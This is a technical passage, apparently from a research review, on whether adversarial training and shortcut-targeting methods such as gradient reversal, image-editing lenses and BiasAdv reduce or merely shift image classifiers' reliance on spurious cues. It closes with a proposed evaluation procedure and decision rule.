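The design of the planted cue also matters. Robust error-minimising noise is designed to keep the loss low even after an adversary has perturbed the image. *CUDA* tested a version with noise of up to 8/255, designed to withstand adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255 gave a ResNet-18 only 48.2% accuracy on ordinary images. Doubling the limit to 8/255 raised this to 78.7%, as expected from the threshold. But a DenseNet-121 reached 81.5% at the smaller limit, close to the 83.3%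 it reached on unaltered data. The strength of a shortcut can therefore depend on the architecture.

Comparing how much of the cue and how much of the core features survive an attack predicts a network's reliance on the cue better than the cue's size alone does. This explains why Shah and colleagues' networks kept the digits and ignored the photographs, and it may explain why larger budgets did not remove the blur. It also means that raising the budget until it covers a known shortcut can increase reliance on that shortcut if the core features are fainter.

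No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plant several shortcuts of different sizes and then train adversarially. Such an experiment would plant a faint noise pattern, a small patch and a strong tint in the same training images, and train networks at several ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, including zero. Each shortcut would match the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. The experiment would then reassign one shortcut at a time to other labels and measure how much accuracy each network loses and how often its predictions follow the reassigned shortcut.

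## Adversaries that target the shortcut instead of the pixels

Training on small pixel perturbations does not stop a classifier from using large cues such as backgrounds. Other methods train the classifier against an adversary that targets the shortcut itself. In some, a person labels the shortcut beforehand. The rest infer it from what a network learns most easily or from what images from the same source have in common.

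### Gradient reversal

An attribute adversary needs a label for the shortcut in every training image, such as the type of background in Waterbirds. An encoder with weights θ turns each image into a list of features. One classification head, with weights ψ₁, predicts the bird from these features. A second head, with weights ψ₂, is the adversary and predicts the background. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\psi_1}\;\max_{\psi_2}\;\Big[L_{\text{bird}}(\theta,\psi_1)-\lambda\,L_{\text{background}}(\theta,\psi_2)\Big],$$

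where λ sets the strength of the adversary. One training step runs as follows.

1. Pass a batch of images through the encoder and compute both heads' predictions from the features.
2. Update the background head to lower its own loss, so that it remains a good test of whether the features reveal the background.
3. Update the bird head to lower the bird loss.
4. Update the encoder to lower the bird loss and raise the background loss.

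A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the background head lets a single backward pass do all of this. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The images stay the same, so no perturbation budget limits how large a cue the method can target. It can also target a property with no particular location in the image, such as a patient's sex in a chest radiograph.

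Labelling the attribute can take a lot of work. In *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), researchers trained melanoma classifiers to unlearn two artefacts of skin photographs, surgical markings and rulers. A colour threshold found many of the markings, but someone had to pick out the rest by eye. Thresholding failed for rulers, probably because hairs have similar pixel values, so the researchers labelled every image by hand. The resulting models were more robust to each artefact than the ordinary classifier.

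The label that the adversary predicts also has to describe the right attribute. Xin and colleagues compared training methods on handwritten digits from several domains, which are groups of images collected under different conditions. The shortcut was the digits' colour, which predicted the image's class to a different degree in each domain. Gradient reversal with the domain as its target reached 58.3% accuracy on held-out domains, compared with 58.5% for standard training. Both colours appear in every domain, so a network can lose all information about the domain and still use colour.

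Removing the attribute from the features also conflicts with predicting the label when the two are correlated. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds match their background, so features that identify every bird also predict the background with 95% accuracy, even if they encode nothing about the scenery. Features that identify the bird 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background, still predict the background 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The adversary's accuracy falls to 50% only when the features no longer identify the bird either. A strong adversary can therefore suppress core features along with the shortcut, unless the experimenter first breaks the correlation by repeating the rare combinations of bird and background in the training data.

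### A test on medical images

Müller and Berens compared gradient reversal with its main rivals on three two-class tasks, each with one known confounder:

- low or high handwritten digits, with thin or thick strokes as the confounder
- chest radiographs with or without fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the confounder
- retinal scans with or without deposits called drusen, with an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of frequencies as the confounder

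The confounder matched the label in 95% of the training images. The first three columns of the table give the AUC on a test set where it matched in only 5% of images. The last three show how often an image's confounder could be correctly predicted from its 30 nearest neighbours in the features used to predict the label (chance is 50%).

| Training | AUC, digits | AUC, chest | AUC, retina | Confounder found, digits (%) | Chest (%) | Retina (%) |
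|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 48 | 52 | 53 |

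Rebalancing repeats images with rare combinations of label and confounder. The last two methods split the features into one part for the label and one for the confounder, and penalise statistical dependence between the parts, each using a different measure of dependence.

Gradient reversal reduced the damage in all three tasks. But rebalancing, which uses the same attribute labels without an adversary, did about as well on digits and much better on chest radiographs. On retinal scans the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. On chest radiographs, gradient reversal without rebalancing deteriorated once the confounder matched the label in more than 90% of training images. With rebalancing it stayed stable up to 98%, as expected from the conflict described above. But adding the adversary to rebalancing lowered the AUC on chest radiographs from 0.84 to 0.72, so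 the correlation can't be the only difficulty. Competing objectives may also be harder to optimise.

The right-hand columns show that much of the information about the confounder remained in the features despite the adversary. One likely reason is that the study's classification heads were linear. Suppose the features of one group form a ring around those of the other. No straight line separates the groups, so a linear adversary does little better than guessing, but an image's nearest neighbours still reveal its group.

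Shortcut information that remains in a model's features does not necessarily affect its predictions. After rebalancing, stroke thickness could be identified from the digit features 84% of the time, yet the AUC was 0.97. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports a similar case, in which one model encoded a sensitive attribute about as strongly as the biased models but had much higher worst-group accuracy. The remaining information could still matter later, because retraining the last layer on biased data may bring the shortcut back.

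Each of these tasks had one known confounder, and Müller and Berens did not measure reliance on any other. They warn that controlling one confounder doesn't rule out others, and they cite earlier work on COVID-19 radiographs, which concluded that models can switch to other cues once one shortcut is removed.

### Lenses that edit the image

An adversary that edits images doesn't need attribute labels. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, placed a small image-to-image network, which they call a lens, in front of a feature extractor. They worked on self-supervised learning, where a program generates the labels, for instance by rotating photographs so that the network can learn to predict the rotation. A watermark makes this task easy because its letters show which way is up, so the network may learn little about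 objects.

With F for the feature extractor and G for the lens, the lens minimises

$$-L\big(F(G(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\|x-G(x)\|_2^2.$$

The first term rewards edits that make the task harder, and the second penalises large changes to the image. In each training step, the lens edits a batch of images, and the extractor usually receives both the edited and original versions. The extractor's update lowers the task loss, while the lens's update raises it, subject to the penalty.

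They tested the lens on CIFAR-10 images with a planted shortcut that revealed the rotation, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to classify the objects. Accuracy was 81.8% without a planted shortcut. A small arrow in the corner reduced it to 17.8%, and the lens raised it back to 76.8%. A shift between the colour channels reduced it to 19.3%, and the lens raised it back to 73.5%.

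The gains were much smaller on ImageNet without planted shortcuts. Across four self-supervised tasks, the lens raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points, compared with 1.0 to 2.1 for ordinary single-step adversarial training. When the same features were used to classify scenes in another dataset, the lens still raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points, while the effect of ordinary adversarial training ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.7.

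The lens erases whatever the network depends on, whether or not it is spurious. With the rotation task, it altered the eyes and noses of dogs even when λ allowed only slight changes, and their legs when λ allowed more. These are core features for recognising dogs. Minderer and colleagues therefore combined features from the edited and unedited images before using them for other tasks. Combining them makes sense when the later task is unknown, but it would make a watermark available again to a classifier that should ignore it. They also found that features from edited images alone did better than the baseline.

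The squared penalty discourages the lens from erasing some shortcuts. Turning a black logo of 20 by 20 pixels white changes 1,200 colour values by 1 each, for a penalty of 1,200. Shifting every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 0.1 gives a penalty of about 1,505. Minderer and colleagues give this as the probable reason the lens could not replace a preprocessing step that standardises colours. A lens with this penalty has much the same difficulty removing background shortcuts as an ℓ2 pixel attack.

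Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary labelled images. Their version has two parts. An attention network produces a mask A with values between 0 and 1, and a replacement network produces new content R. The edited image is

$$I' = A\cdot R+(1-A)\cdot I.$$

In each step, the classifier learns from both the edited image and an unedited copy, while reversed gradients train the lens to raise the classifier's loss. The unedited copy keeps the classifier using the shortcut. Without that copy, training oscillated because the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens removed it, and the lens then stopped removing it.

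The loss penalises mask area above a share ρ of the image, rather than the size of each change. The table gives accuracy in percent on images without the planted cue. The last three rows are for a two-class task, telling geese from pelicans in greyscale images, where guessing gives 50%.

| Planted cue | Free area (ρ) | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 75.1 | 76.7 |
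| Dot whose colour gives the class | 2.5% | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| Dot whose position gives the class | 2.5% | 41.9 | 69.0 |
| None, birds | 5% or 10% | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| Logo | 5% | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| Watermark across the image | 10% | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The lens removed most of the damage from the small cues but only about a third of the damage from the watermark. The best free area for the dot was roughly the size of the dot. With a much larger free area, the lens altered too much of each image and accuracy on unedited images fell. Users of the method therefore need a rough idea of the shortcut's size, though they don't need its label or location.

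Müller, Jacobs and colleagues assume that shortcuts are small and that real features cover more of the image. They acknowledge that backgrounds violate this assumption and leave them to future work. They also trained the lens on chest radiographs, where heatmaps of the classifier's attention moved from text in the corners towards the lungs. They had no test images free of shortcuts, so they could not check whether accuracy improved.

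### Attacking a deliberately biased model

A pixel attack can also target a shortcut if it is computed on a model that relies on one. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *BiasAdv*, first train an auxiliary network with a loss that favours easy examples, on the assumption that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core features. With φ for the auxiliary network's weights and θ for the main classifier's, the altered image is

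$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\tilde x}\;\Big[L(\tilde x,y;\varphi)-\lambda\,L(\tilde x,y;\theta)\Big],$$

where x̃ ranges over small perturbations of x. The first term looks for changes that fool the biased network. The second keeps the main classifier's prediction intact, so that the attack is less likely to damage core features. In one training step, PGD produces the altered images, and the main classifier then learns from both the altered and original images with their original labels.

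One of their tests used photographs of faces labelled young or old, and 99.5% of the training images showed either a young woman or an old man. Altering an old man's photograph to fool the biased network adds features that the network associates with young women, although a person sees almost no difference. The altered image keeps the label "old", so it can substitute for the missing photographs of old women.

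Lim and colleagues also ran AdvProp, which attacks the main classifier, on the same data with the same architecture. The table compares the methods on test faces whose gender conflicts with the training pattern and those whose gender matches it. The figures for matching faces are based on the assumption that the test set has equal numbers of both, which fits the published averages. R is the share of accuracy lost between matching and conflicting faces. LfF is an existing method that gives more weight to images that a biased network gets wrong.

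| Training | Conflicting faces (%) | Matching faces (%) | R for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1 | 99.3 | 0.46 |
| Standard with random noise | 55.0 | 99.4 | 0.45 |
| Standard with AdvProp | 50.7 | 99.5 | 0.49 |
| Standard with BiasAdv | 57.7 | 99.6 | 0.42 |
| LfF | 63.0 | 87.5 | 0.28 |
| LfF with AdvProp | 60.8 | 98.0 | 0.38 |
| LfF with BiasAdv | 72.4 | 91.5 | 0.21 |

This is unusually direct evidence on how attacking pixels differs from attacking a shortcut. Attacking the main classifier raised reliance on gender, while attacking the biased network lowered it. With standard training, both attacks changed accuracy on conflicting faces by several times the variation across three runs. Adding AdvProp to LfF lowered accuracy by an amount within that variation. AdvProp had left reliance on natural spurious features in ImageNet almost unchanged, so its effect evidently depends on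 the data.

BiasAdv still uses pixel perturbations, which can hardly replace one background with another. On photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, adding it to standard training raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points, no more than the variation between runs. The gain was larger, up to 4.9 points, when BiasAdv was combined with JTT.

The attack also depends on what the biased network learns. If a dataset has two shortcuts, the attack will mainly target the dominant one, much as EIIL did on UrbanCars. Lim and colleagues tested four datasets with one labelled bias each, so their results can't show what happens to a second shortcut. One warning sign in their heatmaps is that, without the term that protects the main classifier's prediction, attention moved away from beards and moustaches but often to irrelevant areas such as the background. With the term,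 it moved to areas such as the forehead.

### One perturbation for a whole domain

Xin and colleagues proposed a different way to find the target, domain-wise adversarial training. It requires training images from several known domains, such as animals on grass and animals on snow, and gives all the images in a domain e the same perturbation δ_e:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_e \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_e}\,L(\theta,x+\delta_e,y),\qquad \delta_e=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_e}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

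For each domain in turn, a training step draws a batch, moves δ_e once in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, and shrinks it to the budget if it is too large. The step then adds δ_e to every image in the batch and updates the network. The idea is that a shared perturbation should mostly disrupt the grass, because grass looks similar across a domain while the animals vary.

For small budgets, the difference from ordinary adversarial training comes down to the order of two operations:

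$$\text{ordinary: }\;\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|\qquad\qquad\text{domain-wise: }\;\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\big\|$$

Suppose two images have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each gradient has length 1.41, but their average is (1, 0), which has length 1. The parts that differ between the images cancel, so the penalty applies only to the direction they share.

Xin and colleagues link this to invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features that make the same final classifier best in every domain. Its practical version multiplies the network's output by a dummy number w and penalises the squared derivative of each domain's loss at w = 1. A nonzero derivative means rescaling the output would improve the fit in that domain. They proved that this penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty. The two become equivalent, apart from bias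 terms, if every domain has one image and the perturbation is a small multiple of that image.

The reweighting makes a real difference, as a linear classifier shows. Let s = ⟨θ, x⟩ be its score and r the probability it gives to the wrong label, with labels y = ±1. Then

$$\text{domain-wise: }\;\|\theta\|\,\big|\mathbb{E}[r\,y]\big|\qquad\qquad\text{invariant risk: }\;\big(\mathbb{E}[r\,y\,s]\big)^2$$

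If a classifier relies only on colour, and both classes are equally common and misclassified equally often, the domain-wise penalty is zero. The invariant-risk penalty is generally not zero, because colour is more reliable in some domains than in others. In a deep network, gradients point in different directions for different images, so the domain-wise penalty may not be zero, but the theoretical link between the two penalties is weaker than it first appears.

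The experiments give clear support on one of four datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on domains outside the training set. The second row uses a dataset of animal photographs in which the spurious feature is the setting.

| Test | Standard | Ordinary adversarial training | Domain-wise | Invariant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 58.5 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 72.1 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
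| Photographs, cartoons and sketches | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.1 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 42.0 |

On the objects in unusual settings, the 0.5-point gain is much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 1.6 points. Xin and colleagues also tested backgrounds directly by training on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds typical of the class and testing on images with random backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.6%, which is about 29 more correct answers on 4,185 test images and roughly equal to the sampling error.

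The method's advantage nearly disappeared with a single training domain, where it reached 46.0% on coloured digits, compared with 45.8% for standard training. Its success therefore depends on having domains in which the shortcut's link to the label varies. A watermark that appears in carton images in every domain would be hard to tell from a core feature.

### Training on plausible counterfactuals

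Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, report one of the largest gains on Waterbirds, with a method that resembles adversarial training but works differently. A counterfactual is an image altered just enough to change a classifier's answer, and it is plausible if it still looks like a typical member of the new class. For an image x and a target label ỹ, they look for

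$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+\gamma L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\|x'-x\|_0.$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes a fixed standard classifier predict the target label. The third favours images that are probable for the target class according to a separate density estimate q̂. The last counts the changed values, so it favours edits that change only a few.

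They computed one counterfactual image for each training image, then trained a new network on the altered images with the target labels. Each training step is an ordinary update on, for example, an altered photograph of a waterbird labelled "landbird". They tested the network on unaltered photographs with their original labels. Adversarial training instead keeps the correct label and recomputes the attack as the network learns. The counterfactual method is closer to the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed, relabelled images.

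The comparison therefore includes ordinary perturbations used in the same way, with target labels. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| Training images | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| ℓ2 PGD, target labels | 86.1 | 56.6 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, target labels | 86.0 | 61.7 |
| ℓ2 counterfactuals, target labels | 88.6 | 63.0 |
| Plausible counterfactuals, target labels | 86.5 | 76.1 |

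Sadiku and colleagues report a 12% gain over standard training, though the figures in their table differ by 11.1 points. Both numbers are much larger than the variation between runs, about 1.5 points. The lower scores for ordinary perturbations come from networks that never saw a correctly labelled image, so these scores do not show that adversarial training would do worse than standard training.

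The labels may explain this result. Because the targets were random, only the edit predicted the label, not the bird or background in the original photograph. Perturbations from a classifier that uses backgrounds may contain traces of background features, while sparse edits that fit the target class may contain more of the bird. But the plausible counterfactuals differ from the ℓ2 ones in both sparsity and plausibility, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

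The result also did not carry over to a second dataset, which pairs large dogs with outdoor scenes and small dogs with indoor ones. On that dataset, Sadiku and colleagues claim an advantage over ordinary perturbations but not over standard training, which had a worst-group accuracy of 65.6%. Each dataset has only one labelled shortcut, and the only evidence about which other image regions the network uses comes from heatmaps.

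### Targeting without an adversary

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025), which uses random noise, suggests that the choice of target matters more than the adversary. The method compresses each image into a short list of numbers, each of which ideally controls one property of the image. It adds the most noise to the numbers that correlate most strongly with the label, and trains the classifier to give the same output with and without the noise.

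On digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, accuracy rose from about 10% without noise to 65% to 70% with it. Adding equal noise to all the numbers did not help. On a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 23.9% to 31.0%.

The method assumes that the shortcut predicts the label better than the core features do. This holds for the digits because Pal and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. If a core feature were the better predictor, the method would apply the noise mainly to that feature.

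### What happens to the cues outside the target

The methods differ in what someone has to know beforehand and in what the experiments measured beyond the intended target.

| Method | What someone has to supply | Evidence on other cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | A label for the attribute in each image | None, one confounder per task |
| Lens | A limit on the size or area of the edits | More shape answers on cue-conflict images |
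| BiasAdv | A network biased towards the shortcut | Heatmaps |
| Domain-wise training | A domain label for each image | Overall accuracy in new domains |
| Plausible counterfactuals | A density estimate for each class | Heatmaps |

It is easiest to show that gradient reversal has worked, because a tester can use the same attribute labels to reverse the cue and measure the loss. But its objective does not penalize other shortcuts. On UrbanCars, group DRO with labels for one shortcut more than doubled reliance on the other, and an attribute adversary could well do the same.

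Targeting a broader attribute reduces this risk somewhat. In the pneumonia radiographs, an adversary that targets the metal token leaves dozens of other traces of the hospital. Targeting the hospital itself covers all of them, but it may also remove information about real differences between the two hospitals' patients, and it doesn't address shortcuts unrelated to the hospital.

The methods without attribute labels could in principle weaken shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Of these methods, only the lens was tested on a specific cue that had not been planted. Minderer and colleagues found that it raised the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images, although they had not specified texture as a cue to suppress. As with the quantised networks, a higher share does not necessarily mean better recognition of shapes.

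None of the studies of these five methods reports reliance on a second known shortcut before and after training. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) comes closest, comparing bias mitigation algorithms in general on digits with several sources of bias. It found that the algorithms exploited hidden biases and did not scale to several biases at once. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) notes that methods for several unknown biases are recent, and that the existing ones it discusses mostly suit synthetic images.

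The 2021 investigation also found that results depended heavily on the data used for tuning. This matters for every method here because each has at least one setting, such as λ, ρ or the perturbation budget, that limits how much the adversary can remove.

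## Running the comparison and ruling out other explanations

Most experiments so far measured one kind of cue in each set of networks, so they leave open whether adversarial training reduced reliance on shortcuts overall or replaced one shortcut with another. To distinguish these two outcomes, a tester needs to measure several cues in carefully matched networks and write down the rule for choosing between them before seeing any results.

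### The procedure

1. State the task and list the cues that count as shortcuts for it. Hold back about a third of the list, and look at results for those cues only after every training choice is final.
2. Train standard and adversarial networks with the same architecture, images, weight penalty, learning-rate schedule and number of passes through the data. Use several budgets under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with at least five random seeds for each setting. Add networks trained on random noise of the same size as the attack, to show how much of any change comes from noisy pixels alone.
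3. Test every network on the same images, first intact and then with each cue broken, singly and together. Record both accuracy and output scores.
4. Apply the decision rule to the open cues first and then to the held-back ones.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a study of models that learn from comparisons between pairs of options, takes two precautions that would also work for images. For each seed, it gives every method the same pool of data. It also draws the random numbers for data, training and evaluation from separate streams, so that a change in one step does not alter the random numbers used in the others.

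The same study tests its models both on images where the spurious correlation is reversed and on images where the spurious cue is uninformative. A network that had learned to associate water backgrounds with landbirds would do well on the reversed test, although it still relied on the background. When backgrounds are random, relying on them in either direction only adds errors. Testing both ways matters most for methods that target a known shortcut, because these can overcorrect.

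Comparing budgets under different norms requires a common scale. Gavrikov and colleagues paired budgets that gave similar accuracy on unaltered images, such as an ℓ2 budget of 3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Matching accuracy is more useful here than converting one norm into the other by formula, because differences in accuracy are the main thing that can distort the comparison.

The test set also has to be large enough. With 125 images and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, which would hide most of the changes of interest. With 2,000 images it is less than 2 points.

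### A decision rule

For each cue i, subtract the standard networks' reliance from the adversarial networks' reliance:

$$D_i = R_i^{\text{adv}} - R_i^{\text{std}}$$

Resampling both the seeds and the test images gives a 95% interval for D. The tester also chooses a margin beforehand, here 0.05, as the largest change that would not matter in practice.

- Reliance on a cue has risen if the whole interval is above zero, and fallen if the whole interval is below zero.
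- It is unchanged if the interval includes zero and lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.
- Otherwise the cue is undecided.

The result counts as overall reduction if reliance fell on at least one cue and fell or stayed unchanged on all the others. It counts as substitution if reliance fell on at least one cue and rose on at least one other, whatever happened to the rest. If the test finds a rise but no fall, and some cues are undecided, the result rules out overall reduction but does not distinguish substitution from a general increase. Without the "undecided" category, the lack of significant rises in a small, noisy test would look like evidence that reliance did not rise.

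Testing more cues raises the chance of a false positive. If reliance on ten cues had not changed and the errors were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one 95% interval lay wholly above zero. Using 99.5% intervals reduces this to about 2.5%.

### Unequal accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on intact images, and that alone can change how much accuracy they lose when a cue is broken. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on distribution-shifted images, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images but loses 14 points instead of 5.

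They tested 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted ones very well. The relation is close to a straight line if both accuracies are first converted to log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes the same linear trend across many datasets, architectures and training methods. Taori and colleagues fitted the line to standard models only. If β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts on shifted images for a model with accuracy x on ordinary ones, a model's effective robustness is

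$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

The same calculation works for a single shortcut. The tester uses images in which the cue is broken as the shifted set, and fits the line to standard networks of varying accuracy. A negative ρ then means that a network loses more accuracy than equally accurate standard networks, which is evidence that it relies more on the cue.

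Taori and colleagues also compared each altered model with the standard model it came from, a measure they call relative robustness. The two measures can give conflicting results for adversarial training. In one video test, a model had to classify the hardest frame among several nearly identical ones. Adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better on average than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s did 8.5 points worse on average than the standard ResNet-50. The comparison with the standard model is more useful for choosing which model to use, while the comparison with expected accuracy is better for finding out whether adversarial training changed what the network relies on.

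### Three remedies and their biases

The simplest remedy is to divide the drop in accuracy by the accuracy on intact images, as the reliance measure R does. This corrects for weak networks having less accuracy to lose, but it can overcorrect. Suppose that breaking a cue lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 for every network. A network with 76% accuracy then falls to 53.8%, so R is 0.29, while one with 56% accuracy falls to 31.9%, so R is 0.43. The weaker network appears to rely on the cue much more, even though both lie on the same trend line.

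Chen and colleagues tested only images that both networks classified correctly. This probably favours the more accurate network on every cue, and it can also hide reliance on a shortcut. For example, if the unaltered images include gulls in forests, this selection removes the ones that the adversarially trained network misclassifies because of the forest.

A third remedy is to compare the adversarially trained network with standard networks of the same accuracy. Training the standard networks on fewer images is a reasonable way to lower their accuracy to match. Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32, and the resulting models stayed on the trend line for ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise describes effective robustness on natural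 shifts as unaffected by training set size alone.

Neither result is guaranteed to hold for shortcuts. Halving Waterbirds would leave about 28 images of waterbirds on land, and a network trained on so few exceptions might rely more on the background. Stopping training early favours whichever cue the network learns first, which on UrbanCars was the background. Weakening the standard networks in more than one way is therefore safer. If they all fall near one line, that line is the best baseline of the three remedies, and R is a useful check on it.

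### Three invented cases

The numbers in this table are invented. They show percent accuracy for a standard network, three adversarially trained ones (A, B and C), and a standard network trained on fewer images. The last three columns give R.

| Network (invented) | Intact | Background swapped | Texture altered | Watermark added | R, background | R, texture | R, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
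| Standard | 90.0 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A | 90.0 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 90.0 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 70.0 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 52.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Standard, fewer images | 70.0 | 40.6 | 30.1 | 52.5 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Suppose every difference in R has an interval of ±0.02. For A, the differences from the standard network are −0.05, −0.10 and 0.00. Reliance fell on two cues and stayed unchanged on the third, so the result counts as an overall reduction.

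For B, the differences are +0.10, −0.10 and 0.00, which is substitution. A test of texture alone would have given A and B identical results.

C relies on shortcuts about as much as a standard network of equal accuracy, with differences of only +0.01, −0.01 and 0.00. Its differences from the original standard network are larger (+0.23, +0.26 and +0.15) because C is less accurate on unaltered images. Each alteration divides the odds of a correct answer by about the same factor for both C and the original network: 3.5 for swapping the background, about 5.3 for altering the texture and about 2.1 for adding the watermark. C is still a worse network to use than the original because of its lower accuracy, not greater reliance on shortcuts.

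### Sensitivity to the edit itself

An adversarially trained network may respond differently to an altered image for reasons unrelated to the cue being tested. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, ℓ2 adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on images with strong random noise from 38.0% to 26.1%. The same training raised accuracy from 49.1% to 66.1% on one set of images with locally jumbled detail. If breaking a cue also adds noise or jumbles detail, the resulting change in accuracy will look like a change in reliance on that cue.

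This explanation is likely if the difference between the networks also appears when the same kind of edit leaves the cue's link to the label intact. The remedy is to make that control edit part of the measurement. For backgrounds, the control is a swap within the same class, which *Noise or Signal* introduced for this purpose. For textures, it could be a swap between two images of the same class. With A_c for the accuracy after the control edit, reliance becomes

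$$R_i = \frac{A_c - A_i}{A_c}.$$

Control edits also account for most pasting artefacts, but not for cues that an edit fails to remove. *OAMixer* (2022) notes that ImageNet-9 images with the object removed still contain the object's shadow. A network that classifies such an image correctly may be using the shadow, so the image is a poor test of reliance on the background.

Removing the background creates another problem, because a flat black background is itself unfamiliar to the networks. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places each object on black, on white and on noise with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. The noise depends only on the image's filename, so every network gets the same picture. If two networks differ in the same way on all three backgrounds, the fill colour is unlikely to be the cause.

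### Accuracy near chance

A network that is already guessing cannot get much worse, so differences between networks shrink near chance. ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified, is an extreme case. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a standard ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 60% accuracy on ImageNet would be in the range where models score near chance, so its low score would not be evidence about shortcuts.

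A gap can also narrow because a network has come to perform badly on all images. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports such a case with P-ClArC, a method that removes a known spurious feature from a network's internal representations. The gap between images with and without the feature narrowed, but accuracy on clean images and overall accuracy fell to levels that the paper calls unacceptable.

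The tester can exclude this explanation by varying the strength of the edit and comparing the networks at strengths where both score well above chance. The tester should set the minimum score in advance, for instance 10 points above chance, and leave a cue undecided if the networks don't both reach it at any strength.

### Fine-tuning

Some benchmarks use different labels from the ones a network was trained on, so the tester has to adapt the network. Fine-tuning all the weights without adversarial examples can undo the effects of adversarial training, and the test then measures the effects of fine-tuning instead. A drop in the network's accuracy under attack after fine-tuning suggests that this has happened.

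Whenever possible, the tester should leave the network unchanged and map its predictions to the new labels, as Moayeri and colleagues did for ImageNet-9. If the network needs a new last layer, the tester should freeze the other layers and train the new one with several learning rates and weight penalties. A difference that appears at only one setting is more likely to come from the new layer than from adversarial training.

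### Tuning on the tested shortcut

If a classifier improves on the open cues but not on the held-back ones, that is a sign the tester tuned the budget to the tested shortcuts. Testers can avoid this by choosing every setting based on accuracy on ordinary validation images, with or without an attack.

Some evidence suggests that such tuning does little harm to comparisons. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared architectures tuned on the test set with the same architectures tuned on separate validation data. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts. Both methods ranked the architectures in the same order on CIFAR-10 and on a benchmark of one-dimensional signals. On a text benchmark, the only difference was that two practically tied architectures swapped places.

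That result holds when both networks are tuned in the same way. Adversarial training has extra settings: the norm, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. Tuning these on a shortcut test while leaving the standard network at its defaults gives adversarial training more chances to do well by luck.

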